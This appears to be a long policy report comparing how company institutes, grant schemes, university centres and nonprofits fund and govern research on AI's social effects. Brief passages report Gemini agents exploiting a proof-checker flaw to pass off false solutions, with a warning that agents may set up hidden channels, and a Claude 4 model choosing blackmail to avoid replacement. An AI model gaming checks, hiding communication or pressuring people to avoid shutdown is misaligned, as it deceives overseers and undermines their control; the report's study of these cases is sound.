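If the tests revealed serious risks, Hassabis would consider a coordinated slowdown among the frontier labs. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* interprets this as support for a possible mandatory pause. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the essay, says the plan is short on detail but would improve matters, and describes it as "the least you could do". Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the plan and said everyone at the frontier of AI now agrees that third parties should test AI systems.

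The plan's 30-day wait would delay revenue for Google, and a compulsory test could block a new Gemini model. However, Google's main rivals would face the same delay, and Google is large enough to easily afford its share of the body's costs. If Clark is right that the leading labs already agree on outside testing, Hassabis was stating an industry consensus. Besides, since he chairs the lab and directs the institute, nobody doubted that he could publish his opinions there.

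### Economic policy, utopia and global benefit

Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas's essay on eleven economic policies is the closest to the institute's stated subject, the effect of AGI on society. Having the options side by side is useful because advocates of a particular remedy, such as retraining or a basic income, tend to present it alone.

How useful each policy is depends on how far AI advances. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economists, nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Retraining can't do much about that, because workers as a group have almost no extra income to share. To spread the gains, a government would have to tax the owners of AI or give the public a stake in what they own. Google is one of the largest of those owners, so an economist who writes about these policies for its institute is writing about measures that would affect Google's own wealth.

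In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026) discusses what people should want from AGI. According to the essay's summary, "averting apocalypse is not enough", and people also need visions of utopia. An obvious objection is that several twentieth-century regimes had a detailed picture of the perfect society and forced it on everyone else. Cave tries to learn from that history and proposes a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope", which would use AGI to help create the conditions for human flourishing.

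Cave starts from the possibility that AGI will transform society and asks which transformations people should choose. Someone who thought companies shouldn't build AGI would first ask whether they should. Leaving that question out isn't a fault in the essay, but a company that hopes to build AGI will find Cave's question more comfortable.

The institute also published an essay, *The case for global benefit from AI*, soon after the launch. Curi had mentioned global access as one of its opening themes, and the subject fits Manyika's remark about humanity as a whole.

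### The essays on agents

In an essay on societies of agents published on 24 September, Bratton and colleagues write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", meaning a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. The abilities of a network of agents depend heavily on its "scaffold", the rules and procedures that connect its parts. They add that a well-organised network can often outperform a nominally smarter single model, according to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*.

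If they are right, Hassabis's plan has a gap. His standards body would test models one by one before release, but the dangerous abilities might appear only later, when a customer connects many models and tools that each passed the test. A tester could in principle examine each model with a few common scaffolds, but not with every combination that customers will invent. The two essays therefore differ on what regulators should examine. Manyika is on both sides of a related disagreement, since he co-wrote this essay and also signed the launch essay, which treats AGI as a single system.

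Bratton and colleagues write that a network's performance doesn't depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a given role. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts this for the quality of the work but insists that a named person must answer for the whole system. He published this sensible objection on LinkedIn and his own website.

The other essay on agents, *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*, appears to build on a Google DeepMind paper of 3 September. In the paper's experiment, researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical problems, including some unproved conjectures. They told the agents not to cheat and warned them that any attempt would be noticed. The agents could use a public forum, a shared knowledge library and a channel for complaints.

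In the first hour the agents solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs and shared it through the library. Over the next 27 minutes, agents began submitting "solutions" to the remaining problems. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that 9 agents exploited the flaw on purpose, 5 held back until they saw others getting ahead, and 62 never noticed it. The other 24 refused to cheat, and some of them reported the cheats.

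The Indian Express's *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the whistleblower agents audited false proofs, organised boycotts and proposed fixes for the checker without a human telling them to. They used the same channels through which the cheating had spread. The researchers concluded that developers shouldn't simply cut off communication between agents, because the agents may set up hidden channels. They recommended open channels that people can monitor, with penalties that increase for repeated offences.

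This is the most awkward subject for Google on the institute's list, because the agents that disobeyed their instructions were Google's. But the researchers had already published the results in a paper, so the institute wasn't the first to disclose them. The conclusion is also fairly encouraging for a company that wants to deploy large numbers of agents, because it is about how to run swarms of them rather than whether to. That conclusion comes from one experiment, in which mathematical proofs were at stake.

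### Who writes the essays

By November, the institute had published at least nine pieces, including the launch essay and Tim Genewein's essay on what comes after AGI. Google publishes no breakdown of the authors by employer, so the following count is our own.

| Essay | Authors | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing the DeepMind Institute | Legg, Manyika, Hassabis | Google and Google DeepMind |
| The case for reasoning transparency | Shah, Dragan | Google DeepMind |
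| A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age | Hassabis | Google DeepMind and Alphabet |
| Principles for a new utopianism | Cave | University of Cambridge |
| Artificial symbiotic intelligence | Bratton, Agüera y Arcas, Manyika | Google (Bratton as a visiting researcher) |
| What comes after AGI (subject) | Genewein | Google DeepMind |
| Economic policy for AGI | Jacobs, Imas | Not counted |
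| The case for global benefit from AI | Not counted | Not counted |
| Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm | Not counted | Not counted |

This count excludes three essays, because the home page doesn't give employers for Jacobs and Imas, and the site's menu lists the last two essays by title only. Of the other six, only Cave's has an author with no stated post at Google. Bratton's would be a second if he counts as an outsider, but he is hard to classify, because a visiting researcher may have a career elsewhere but still benefits from being hosted by Google.

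Between one and five of the nine essays have an outside author, depending on who wrote the three uncounted essays and whether Bratton counts as an outsider. The institute's directors wrote or co-wrote at least three of the nine. For now, the forum is mainly a place where Google's researchers publish, though its founders expect more contributions from outside Google, and it has had little time to attract them since opening in September.

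### Whether the hosts allow real disagreement

The best argument for the institute's format is that readers can see all of an essay's reasoning. They can check each step of Cave's argument for a new kind of utopianism, so it matters much less who paid for the website, whereas outsiders have to trust Anthropic's staff when they report something from internal records. Because Cave signs his essay, it will also affect his reputation at Cambridge, which gives him a reason not to write anything he would be ashamed of there. If Google refused one of his essays, he could publish it elsewhere and say that Google had refused it.

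The disclaimer that authors speak for themselves is also useful, because it lets Google publish essays that contradict its lobbyists or each other. Without it, Google would have to edit out disagreements among its staff, since any of them could look like a change of policy. Legg and Hassabis differ by several years on when AGI will arrive, and readers are better off knowing that.

These protections are much stronger for a professor than for an employee. Shah and Dragan can't take a rejected essay to another publisher as easily as a professor can, because Google DeepMind reviews its researchers' papers before publication and decides their promotions. Protecting authors also doesn't help people the editor never invites. Suppose Legg had to choose one essay on military AI from twenty candidates, all of them honest and competent. He could pick the one Google would like best without changing a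 word of it, and the collection would then lean towards its host even though every author was sincere.

Military AI is a good test of the institute as a forum, because people inside the company disagree about it. Google has opened its AI to the US military for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind had made a ban on military use a condition of its sale to Google. The change caused discontent among staff, according to Huxiu's *人工智能时代，哲学能做什么？* (2026), a translation of a profile of the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel. The dispute is highly relevant to a forum for debate about powerful AI, and the institute would have informed people on both sides in its own offices. Yet none of its known essays is devoted to the dispute, and none is mainly about Google's market power.

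The directors may not have got round to these subjects yet. Legg seems willing to consider ideas that could cost Google money. According to Constantin, he told the Financial Times that a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". But he said this in a newspaper interview rather than on the institute's site. So far, the essays that come closest to opposing Google's interests ask for things that Google's leaders also support or that would bind its competitors equally. An essay against Google's military contracts, or a critic's reply to Hassabis on the same site, would be much better evidence that the hosts accept disagreement they haven't chosen.

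## The case for company money spent on outside researchers

A frontier lab could also pay outside researchers to study deployment. A university economist would keep her post and her reputation, and the company would supply money, data or credits for using its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that technology firms shouldn't decide alone how society deploys AI, and invites independent organisations to challenge assumptions, including the company's own. Anthropic later founded an institute, but when it launched its Economic Futures program in 2025, it said that no single organisation could answer the questions AI raises for the economy.

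A practical reason to fund outside researchers is that some of the most useful studies would involve running a programme for thousands of people, which an AI company has neither the authority nor the experience to do. In the agenda for its research fund, Anthropic suggests testing reforms to unemployment insurance, long-term income payments that people could live on, and guaranteed jobs like those of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave unemployed Americans public work in the 1930s. It also suggests a "fire drill" in which a US state would rapidly expand selected job programmes to test whether they could handle mass layoffs. Anthropic's own economists could model such a drill, but running one would require a state government and an experienced research organisation.

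### Large grants from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic began with small grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for research that could be finished in six months, plus $5,000 in credits and advice on using data from the Economic Index. According to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, a team of economists inside the company planned to award 20 to 50 grants.

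A year later Anthropic concluded that it couldn't manage many small grants, and it switched to large ones. Most grants from the $200 million fund will be between $5 million and $30 million, and Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million. At those sizes the money would cover about 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with a record of large field experiments can apply, but individuals can't in their own names.

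Anthropic gave few details when it announced the fund, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. The later agenda mentions neither an outside selection panel nor a right to publish without the company's consent, though the separate request for proposals may cover both. Anthropic does want grantees to publicly share what they learn at key milestones, because early evidence can be more useful than an answer that comes late. In late November, the company's page on the fund, *Economic Futures*, listed the research priorities but no grantees, so outsiders couldn't yet judge how Anthropic chooses them.

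Many of the topics come from Anthropic's own policy framework, so outsiders will largely be testing the company's ideas. That is still worth doing, and some topics are uncomfortable for Anthropic, such as who would bear the cost of taxes on AI companies' profits or on tokens, the small units of text that models process. Anthropic also welcomes ambitious proposals outside its five priorities. But all five are about helping people and institutions adapt to AI, and none is about whether companies should release it more slowly.

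The OpenAI Foundation has a similar programme. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, announced an initial $250 million for measuring AI's economic effects, supporting workers through disruption and finding ways to share the gains. Most of its methods are on Anthropic's list, but the Foundation will also build a team to do some of the work itself. The programme is part of a plan to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas including health, jobs and AI resilience, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

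The Foundation is a nonprofit, but its wealth depends on OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put its equity at roughly $130 billion. By September 2026 it held 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth an estimated $250 billion, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. A billion dollars is 0.4% of that, so the Foundation can easily afford its research programme. But a finding that badly damaged OpenAI's business would also reduce the Foundation's wealth. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the announcement, co-founded OpenAI.

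### OpenAI's outside economists and policy grants

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the two institutes is its Economic Research team. OpenAI lists three professors, from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and Wharton, who work with the team part-time as "Economists in Residence" and lead their own projects. Three doctoral students are visiting researchers. The team also runs the Economic Research Exchange, a scheme for outside economists. Its first cohort has 14 projects.

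More than 400 people and organisations responded to OpenAI's separate call for policy grants, and 14 projects will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. Each project will receive an average of about $71,000 in cash for six months' work, with results due in 2027. The recipients vary in their politics and subjects. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that follow people between jobs, while the Tax Foundation will study how governments could raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits.

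OpenAI stands to benefit from some of this work. The Abundance Institute will compare how US states can expand their electricity supply to meet demand from data centres, which OpenAI needs. But the Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs of uncontrolled recursive self-improvement and say when they should trigger a response. If governments adopted those criteria, OpenAI could have to act on them.

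### Free use of the models

Some schemes provide only credits or free accounts. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten schemes that give academics access to AI models or computing power, six of them from frontier labs. Six of the ten didn't state how long access would last. Seven published no measure of whether anyone used the access or what research came of it, although some reported how many awards they had made.

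Lavinda, a chemist, also described her own award, a workspace with 25 accounts for her research group. Her university requires staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Eighteen days after she asked for permission, she had received only an automated ticket. A company that counts awards could record hers as a success before her students were allowed to use it. This is one case at one university. Lavinda also used AI models to help code the ten schemes, and the two rounds of coding disagreed on some of the other questions.

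Credits also make researchers dependent on the company in a less obvious way. A researcher who designs a two-year study around one company's model needs access to it for two years. If the company never promised access for a set period, it can end it without explaining why.

### One scheme from call to publication

OpenAI has published enough about the Exchange to show where a company keeps its influence over outside work. One of the chosen projects, by Federico Huneeus and Felix Tintelnot of Duke University, is about AI in production networks, in which firms buy from and sell to one another. Huneeus is also a senior economist at Chile's central bank, according to La Tercera's *Chileno es seleccionado por OpenAI para medir el impacto económico*.

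OpenAI's influence begins with its request for proposals. In the request, dated 8 June, OpenAI (2026) set out ten groups of questions and said that it would consider others. The list includes hard questions, such as who fails to benefit from AI and whether AI concentrates markets or makes firms dependent on a platform. But applicants had to explain how data on the use of OpenAI's tools would help answer their question. An economist who wanted to study firms that had rejected AI, or that used only Claude, would have found this difficult.

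OpenAI also chose the projects. When it launched the Exchange, OpenAI (2026) said it would review the submissions itself and notify the winners by 31 July, less than four weeks after the deadline. It named no outside reviewers. Its criteria included methodological rigour, feasibility and relevance to its own economists' priorities. According to the application form, applicants whose proposals fitted those priorities could expect a conversation about ways of working and a technical screening of whoever would analyse the data.

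Each project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, so a year-long project would get $115,000. The researchers use OpenAI's data under a non-disclosure agreement and never see users' conversations. They or their assistants must do the hands-on analysis. OpenAI may have made this rule mainly to save its staff time, but it also protects the research, because no employee can quietly pick the numbers that go into a paper.

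The researchers have to share intermediate findings with OpenAI, so the company will learn of an awkward result well before the public does. They keep their independence in study design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

A demand for context lacks the fairly clear limits of a privacy or legal check. Suppose Huneeus and Tintelnot found that firms gained nothing when their suppliers adopted ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't rewrite the analysis, but it could ask for a longer discussion of why the gains might come later, and the two sides could argue about the wording for months. The request for proposals sets no deadline for the review and doesn't settle who decides such a dispute or who owns the results. The binding terms are in the contracts researchers sign,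 so they may have negotiated better ones.

A disappointing result could also stay private without anyone blocking it. OpenAI requires at least one written output, but a memo is enough. If researchers turned their exciting findings into papers and their dull ones into memos, the published studies would make AI's effects look larger than they are.

Finally, OpenAI decides whether there will be another round. The longest projects it described in the request last a year, and an economist who has spent that year learning to use OpenAI's data will probably want to use it again. Anthropic's small grants show how easily a company can change direction. Someone who won $50,000 under the original scheme can't get another $50,000 now, even though nobody objected to the findings.

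### From a salary to a grant

Critics can reply that a researcher who doesn't depend on the company for a salary may still depend on it for a grant. The degree of dependence varies by recipient. A tenured professor who lost a $115,000 grant would have to drop a project but would keep her job. A nonprofit that had hired 30 people with a $10 million grant might have to dismiss them. Anthropic's change to large grants allows more ambitious studies but also makes each recipient more dependent on Anthropic.

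Researchers with several funders depend less on any one of them. Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University is in OpenAI's Exchange, and he also has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. He therefore risks less by annoying OpenAI than a doctoral student with no other support would.

People who haven't received a grant may be cautious too. Nearly 400 applicants for OpenAI's policy grants got nothing, and many of them may apply again. That gives them a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, even if the company never pressures anyone. Only evidence can show whether such incentives change what researchers find.

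### Pooled funds, outside panels and the right to publish

Companies can give up some of this power by paying into a common fund that someone else manages, letting outside experts choose the projects, or guaranteeing the researchers' right to publish.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to a $15 million mathematics initiative, as NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* reported. The Simons Foundation manages the initiative and awards the money, so a mathematician who finds a mistake in one of OpenAI's proofs can apply for support without asking OpenAI. The companies still influenced the subject of the research, since OpenAI wants the initiative to help mathematicians examine results that OpenAI recently published. Pooling money also works best when the contributors' interests differ. If every AI company paid into a fund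 for economic research, none of them would welcome a study that supported heavy taxes on AI profits.

Schmidt Sciences offers a good model of outside selection. It awarded over $3 million to 19 studies of AI and jobs, with grants of up to $200,000. Leading economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, helped find and choose the winners from more than 300 applicants, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). An AI company could easily copy this process. Acemoglu and Autor had already reviewed the scenarios paper by Anthropic's economists, so they were evidently willing to criticise a lab's work.

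OpenAI has promised publication rights in one scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reported that the company committed the money in November to a research network on AI and children, whose teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms are much stronger than those in the Exchange's request for proposals. The difference may be partly due to data, because a company has a legitimate reason to check a paper based on its users' records for breaches of privacy, but that wouldn't justify reviewing the paper's "context".

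| Scheme | Size | Who selects | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's $200 million fund | Mostly $5–30 million a project | No outside panel in the agenda | Sharing at milestones; no explicit right to publish |
| OpenAI's Exchange | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month | OpenAI | Review by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | OpenAI | Results due in 2027; no explicit right to publish |
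| OpenAI's child-safety network | $2 million | Unclear | Teams control their conclusions |
| Simons mathematics initiative | $15 million | Simons Foundation | Unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI at Work | Over $3 million | Panel with outside economists | Unclear |

None of these schemes clearly has all three protections. Anthropic's fund and OpenAI's Exchange, the two company-funded schemes that deal most directly with AI's economic effects, haven't publicly promised any of the three.

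A company can avoid some of the trouble by publishing its data. With *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), OpenAI released figures on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. Anyone can download them, so an economist doesn't need to win a place in the Exchange to use them. But she can study only the categories OpenAI chose to release, and the figures alone aren't enough to study production networks.

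Companies find it hardest to give up the choice of research subjects, which outside panels and publication rights don't limit. The OpenAI Foundation has been less controlling with community groups. It gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which may use any AI tool or none, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Most of that money will support local services, arts and journalism, but a funder could give a research centre money on the same terms and let its economists decide what to study.

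## The case for university centres and independent nonprofits

Funders who give unrestricted money for AI research usually give it to a university centre or an independent nonprofit. Defenders of these organisations argue that, unlike company institutes, they offer researchers an employer that doesn't sell AI. An Anthropic economist who wanted governments to block the next Claude model for two years would be arguing against her employer's financial interests, whereas a professor could publish the same argument and carry on with her job as usual.

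The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar case in *Introducing LawZero*, when he founded a nonprofit of that name in Montréal to design safer kinds of AI. He intended it to "prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". He compared AI development to driving a family up a new mountain road in thick fog, with no signs or guardrails, and argued that companies and countries are going too fast because they are competing. His argument is about incentives, so it would hold even if everyone at the labs were honest and careful. A researcher outside that competition can spend three years on a safer design without worrying that a rival will launch first.

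Outsiders have published results that AI companies probably didn't welcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Why donate?* that its randomised trial found experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimate how much AI tools help their productivity. This is a problem for anyone who relies on users' own estimates of the time AI saves them. Such a result can go out of date quickly as the tools improve, and one trial doesn't prove that an AI company would have withheld it, since Anthropic published an awkward study of its own workforce. But METR could choose the question and publish the answer without needing approval from a company that sells coding tools.

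### What a university protects

A university centre usually has no legal identity of its own, so the university employs the centre's staff and signs its contracts. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI all belong to their universities, so an AI company that dislikes their work can't dismiss their directors.

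A tenured professor in the United States has a permanent post, which the university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Her salary comes from the university's general income, such as tuition fees, public money and gifts from people who may have no interest in AI. Rules on academic freedom give her editorial independence and largely let her set her own agenda, so she can publish her results and call an AI company reckless without a dean's approval.

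Academic journals add peer review, in which other specialists look for mistakes in a paper and can demand further work or advise the editor to reject it. The DeepMind Institute has announced no review this strict for its essays. But reviewers normally see only what the authors send them. If a paper relies on a lab's confidential logs, reviewers can question the method but can't check the data, so peer review is weakest on the subjects where labs hold most of the evidence.

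These protections mainly cover professors. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of a centre's daily work, typically have fixed-term posts that depend on grants. If a large grant ended, the centre could close without anyone infringing a professor's academic freedom.

A university can also withdraw support from a centre for reasons that have nothing to do with AI companies. Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab is part of the Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*. The faculty also has to teach students and accommodate other philosophers. If it decided that AI research was taking up too many posts or moving too far from philosophy, it could let contracts lapse. The lab couldn't easily move elsewhere with its funding, because it isn't a separate organisation.

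### An endowed chair at Oxford

The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit founded and chaired by Brendan McCord, provided the initial support for the HAI Lab. It also endowed the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI. The first holder, Philipp Koralus, studies human reasoning and leads the lab. He wants to train "philosopher-technologists" who can turn philosophical ideas into open-source software and AI systems.

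An endowment is about the safest funding a researcher can have. The donor gives a sum, the university invests it, and the returns pay the professor's salary for as long as the chair exists. For example, a £5 million endowment would provide £200,000 a year if the university spent 4% of it annually. A donor who disliked the professor's work couldn't normally take the capital back. Project money is less safe because the donor can decline to renew it. Oxford's announcement doesn't include the size of the endowment or the length of the support for the lab, but Koralus's post is probably safer than those of the people he hires.

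Donors have the most influence earlier, when they agree with the university on what the money is for. The HAI Lab's mission includes building reason, decentralisation and human autonomy into AI. Decentralisation is contested, because some people think society would be safer if only a few closely supervised organisations had the most capable models. A philosopher who held that view would be free to defend it at Oxford, but he wouldn't be the obvious person to run this lab. Koralus may well have believed in the mission before Cosmos offered any money, in which case nobody had to persuade him of it.

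Cosmos also connects the lab to Anthropic through Jack Clark, a founding fellow of Cosmos who now leads The Anthropic Institute. The University of Oxford presented Clark as a distinguished supporter of Cosmos and didn't mention any role for him in its appointments or research. The tie is weak, but a journalist who asked the HAI Lab for an independent opinion of Clark's institute ought to know about it.

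Some academics work directly with the company institutes. Stephen Cave, who wrote the DeepMind Institute's essay on utopianism, is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre and co-directs Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Google can't dismiss him from either post. But if many heads of university centres wrote for Google's institute, it would be harder to find a senior academic with no ties to the institute to review it.

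### Separate boards

A nonprofit employs its own staff, signs its own contracts and answers to its own board rather than to a university faculty. METR and LawZero work this way, as does GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. The board can replace the director or change the mission, so the organisation's structural independence depends largely on who sits on the board.

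In January, LawZero (2026) announced a board of six. Its chair is Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, and the other members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. The former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven became the first member of a separate advisory council. A recruitment firm, a consultancy for nonprofits and a law firm helped LawZero with the appointments and its governance, and such outside help makes a founder less likely to just pick friends.

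However, LawZero's board isn't entirely separate from the people it supervises. Bengio is a director as well as co-president and scientific director, so he helps oversee himself. Another director, Valérie Pisano, runs Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. LawZero began inside Mila, which is now its operating partner. If the two organisations disagreed about a bill, Pisano would have duties to both. Small organisations often have such overlaps, and these ones don't give an AI company any power over LawZero, but they would count against its independence under a strict definition.

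The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose *Our Team* page lists board members from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and several universities. The mix is presumably deliberate, since companies and their critics need somewhere to talk. No single company controls the board, but directors from all five could take part if it discussed a study of whether large AI developers had too much power.

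### A design that labs have less reason to build

LawZero uses its independence to work on what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a model that would have no goals and would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true given other statements. AI companies, by contrast, build agents to pursue goals.

Suppose a chemical company's AI agent proposes to order a substance. The Scientist AI would receive a description of the situation and calculate the probability that the order will cause harm. If the probability was too high, a guardrail would block the order. The model would learn from what people write, but it would treat each sentence as evidence about the writer, not as a fact. If a supplier claimed on its website that the substance was safe, the model would consider possible reasons for the claim, including that the supplier wanted to sell the substance. The model would also keep no memory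 between questions, which should make it harder for it to pursue its own plan.

A lab that sells agents could use such a guardrail, but it has less reason to centre its research on a model without goals. Bengio can do that because LawZero doesn't need to sell anything this year. His project is technical safety research, though, and it leaves open how much risk of harm to accept before the guardrail blocks an action. A hospital and an online shop would probably choose different limits.

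Funding limits what LawZero can attempt. LawZero (2025) reports that it had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, including a grant from the Gates Foundation. That is less than a fifth of what Anthropic set aside for outside economic research. The board's priorities for 2026 included fundraising and a strategy for obtaining computing power, which LawZero may have to rent from companies that also build AI.

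Bengio also depends on the labs for some of his evidence. One of his reasons for founding LawZero was that a Claude 4 model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. He learned this from Claude 4's system card, in which Anthropic reports its own tests of the model. If Anthropic had not published that result, Bengio would have had a weaker case for an organisation outside the labs.

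### METR's donors and free tokens

METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It lists 27 technical staff, so it is about as large as The Anthropic Institute was at launch. METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI.

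METR's rule on donations from lab employees used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if the employees weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense, because an employee who owns shares in a lab has much the same financial interest as the lab. But it means METR now turns away donors who understand its work and can probably afford to support it. Barnes also wrote that a lack of funds was to some degree limiting recruitment, because AI companies were offering such high pay.

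METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant", for evaluations and its own research and engineering. Barnes said that several labs provided free access even when METR wasn't carrying out a particular evaluation, and she listed this among the reasons why METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". Without the free tokens, METR would have to raise more money or do less work. Having several suppliers makes METR less dependent on any one lab for general research, but if a lab withdraws access to a model that METR wants to test, no other lab can supply it.

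METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. This should cover the tokens, but researchers can also have a stake in their own earlier ideas. METR developed a prototype of an approach in which developers plan stronger safeguards for when tests show that their models have become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies built on it. If someone asked METR whether such policies work, it would be judging its own idea, which rules about donations could not prevent.

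METR's mission also restricts what it studies. It wants the world to "avoid catastrophic mistakes" with AI, and its best-known result is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. METR has since measured a faster pace. These figures matter a great deal for forecasts of AI's effects on work, but METR does not study how AI affects, for example, a paralegal's wages.

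### One large donor at Epoch AI

METR names its main donors but doesn't state how much each gave, so readers can't tell how much funding it would lose if one of them left. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and tests AI models, lists donations of $70,000 or more in *Funders* and gives most of the amounts. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022. The other donations with a published amount add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied roughly 96% of the published total. Its October 2026 grant was $22.7 million, nearly as much as all its earlier grants combined.

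Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income must be lower, because Epoch also earns money from contracts, though it doesn't publish how much. Even so, if Coefficient stopped funding it, Epoch would have to shrink drastically or find a new main donor. Coefficient doesn't sell AI and has no obvious reason to want a flattering result for any particular model. But its staff will have views about which questions deserve money, and Epoch has to take those views into account.

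Epoch also works for companies whose models it tests. It lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and with investors such as Bridgewater. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Before accepting a partner, it considers six questions, including whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Epoch says it cares "deeply" about this independence, but doesn't describe it as an absolute condition.

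The most delicate of these engagements is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems that Epoch created in partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI advertises its models' scores on this test, which it helped create. The scoring may be fair, but anyone who compares OpenAI's score with a rival's needs to know about the partnership and whether OpenAI could see any of the problems beforehand. Epoch has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It lists the years of each engagement but not the date it first told the public. That date matters because a disclosure made months after a score is published comes too late for people who have already relied on the score.

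Epoch too holds semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares would gain value if AI advanced quickly, which is when its research would matter most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means that an organisation known for neutral data on AI progress would make some money if investors became more optimistic about AI.

The field's donors and advisers overlap. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support METR and Epoch, and LawZero's *Team* page lists METR's founder and chief executive. Any agreement among METR, Epoch and LawZero therefore shouldn't count as three completely separate opinions, though none of this suggests that anyone is trying to control the results.

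### The arrangements compared

The table compares the two company institutes with Oxford's HAI Lab and METR. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) calls Anthropic's institute "a business unit", which fits what Anthropic has published about it. The DeepMind Institute's planned topics include science, education, policy and philosophy, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

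| | The Anthropic Institute | DeepMind Institute | Oxford's HAI Lab | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Part of Anthropic | "A platform"; legal status not disclosed | Part of the university | Separate nonprofit |
| Appointment of leaders | Anthropic chose a co-founder | Three senior Google and Alphabet figures; procedure not disclosed | A professor at Oxford; procedure not in the announcement | Led by its founder; procedure not on its "About" page |
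| Source of funds | Anthropic; budget not disclosed | Not disclosed | Cosmos Institute; amounts not in the announcement | Donations and a small EU contract; no amounts on its "About" page |
| Agenda | Jobs, threats, AI in use, AI-driven research | Effects of AGI on society, from science to philosophy | Turning philosophical ideas into software | Abilities of AI agents and loss of control |
| Right to publish | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Academic freedom; no specific terms in the announcement | Publishes its own research; Anthropic redacted much of one report |
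| Access to models | Information that only developers have | Google staff have inside access; outside authors' access not disclosed | No special access announced | Free tokens and some inside access, if companies agree |

Google and Anthropic could fill several of the gaps in a day. They would give up little by granting a written right to publish, unless they expected to use a veto.

The company institutes' advantage in access depends on the project. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws and later tested whether AI could exploit them. Firefox's code is public, so an outside group with enough tokens could have attempted much the same work, unless Anthropic's safeguards against hacking blocked it.

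## Can outsiders get the access they need?

Defenders of company institutes say that researchers have to work inside a lab to see the information it holds. Critics reply that labs choose to withhold their records and could share them with a university. Both sides can cite Anthropic. It founded its institute to study AI with information from inside the company, but in the institute's agenda it also asks whether there are tools that would let "a broad set of people, not just frontier AI companies" study real-world AI use.

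The answer depends on which records a researcher needs.

| What only the developer holds | Deployment questions that need it | What outsiders can use instead |
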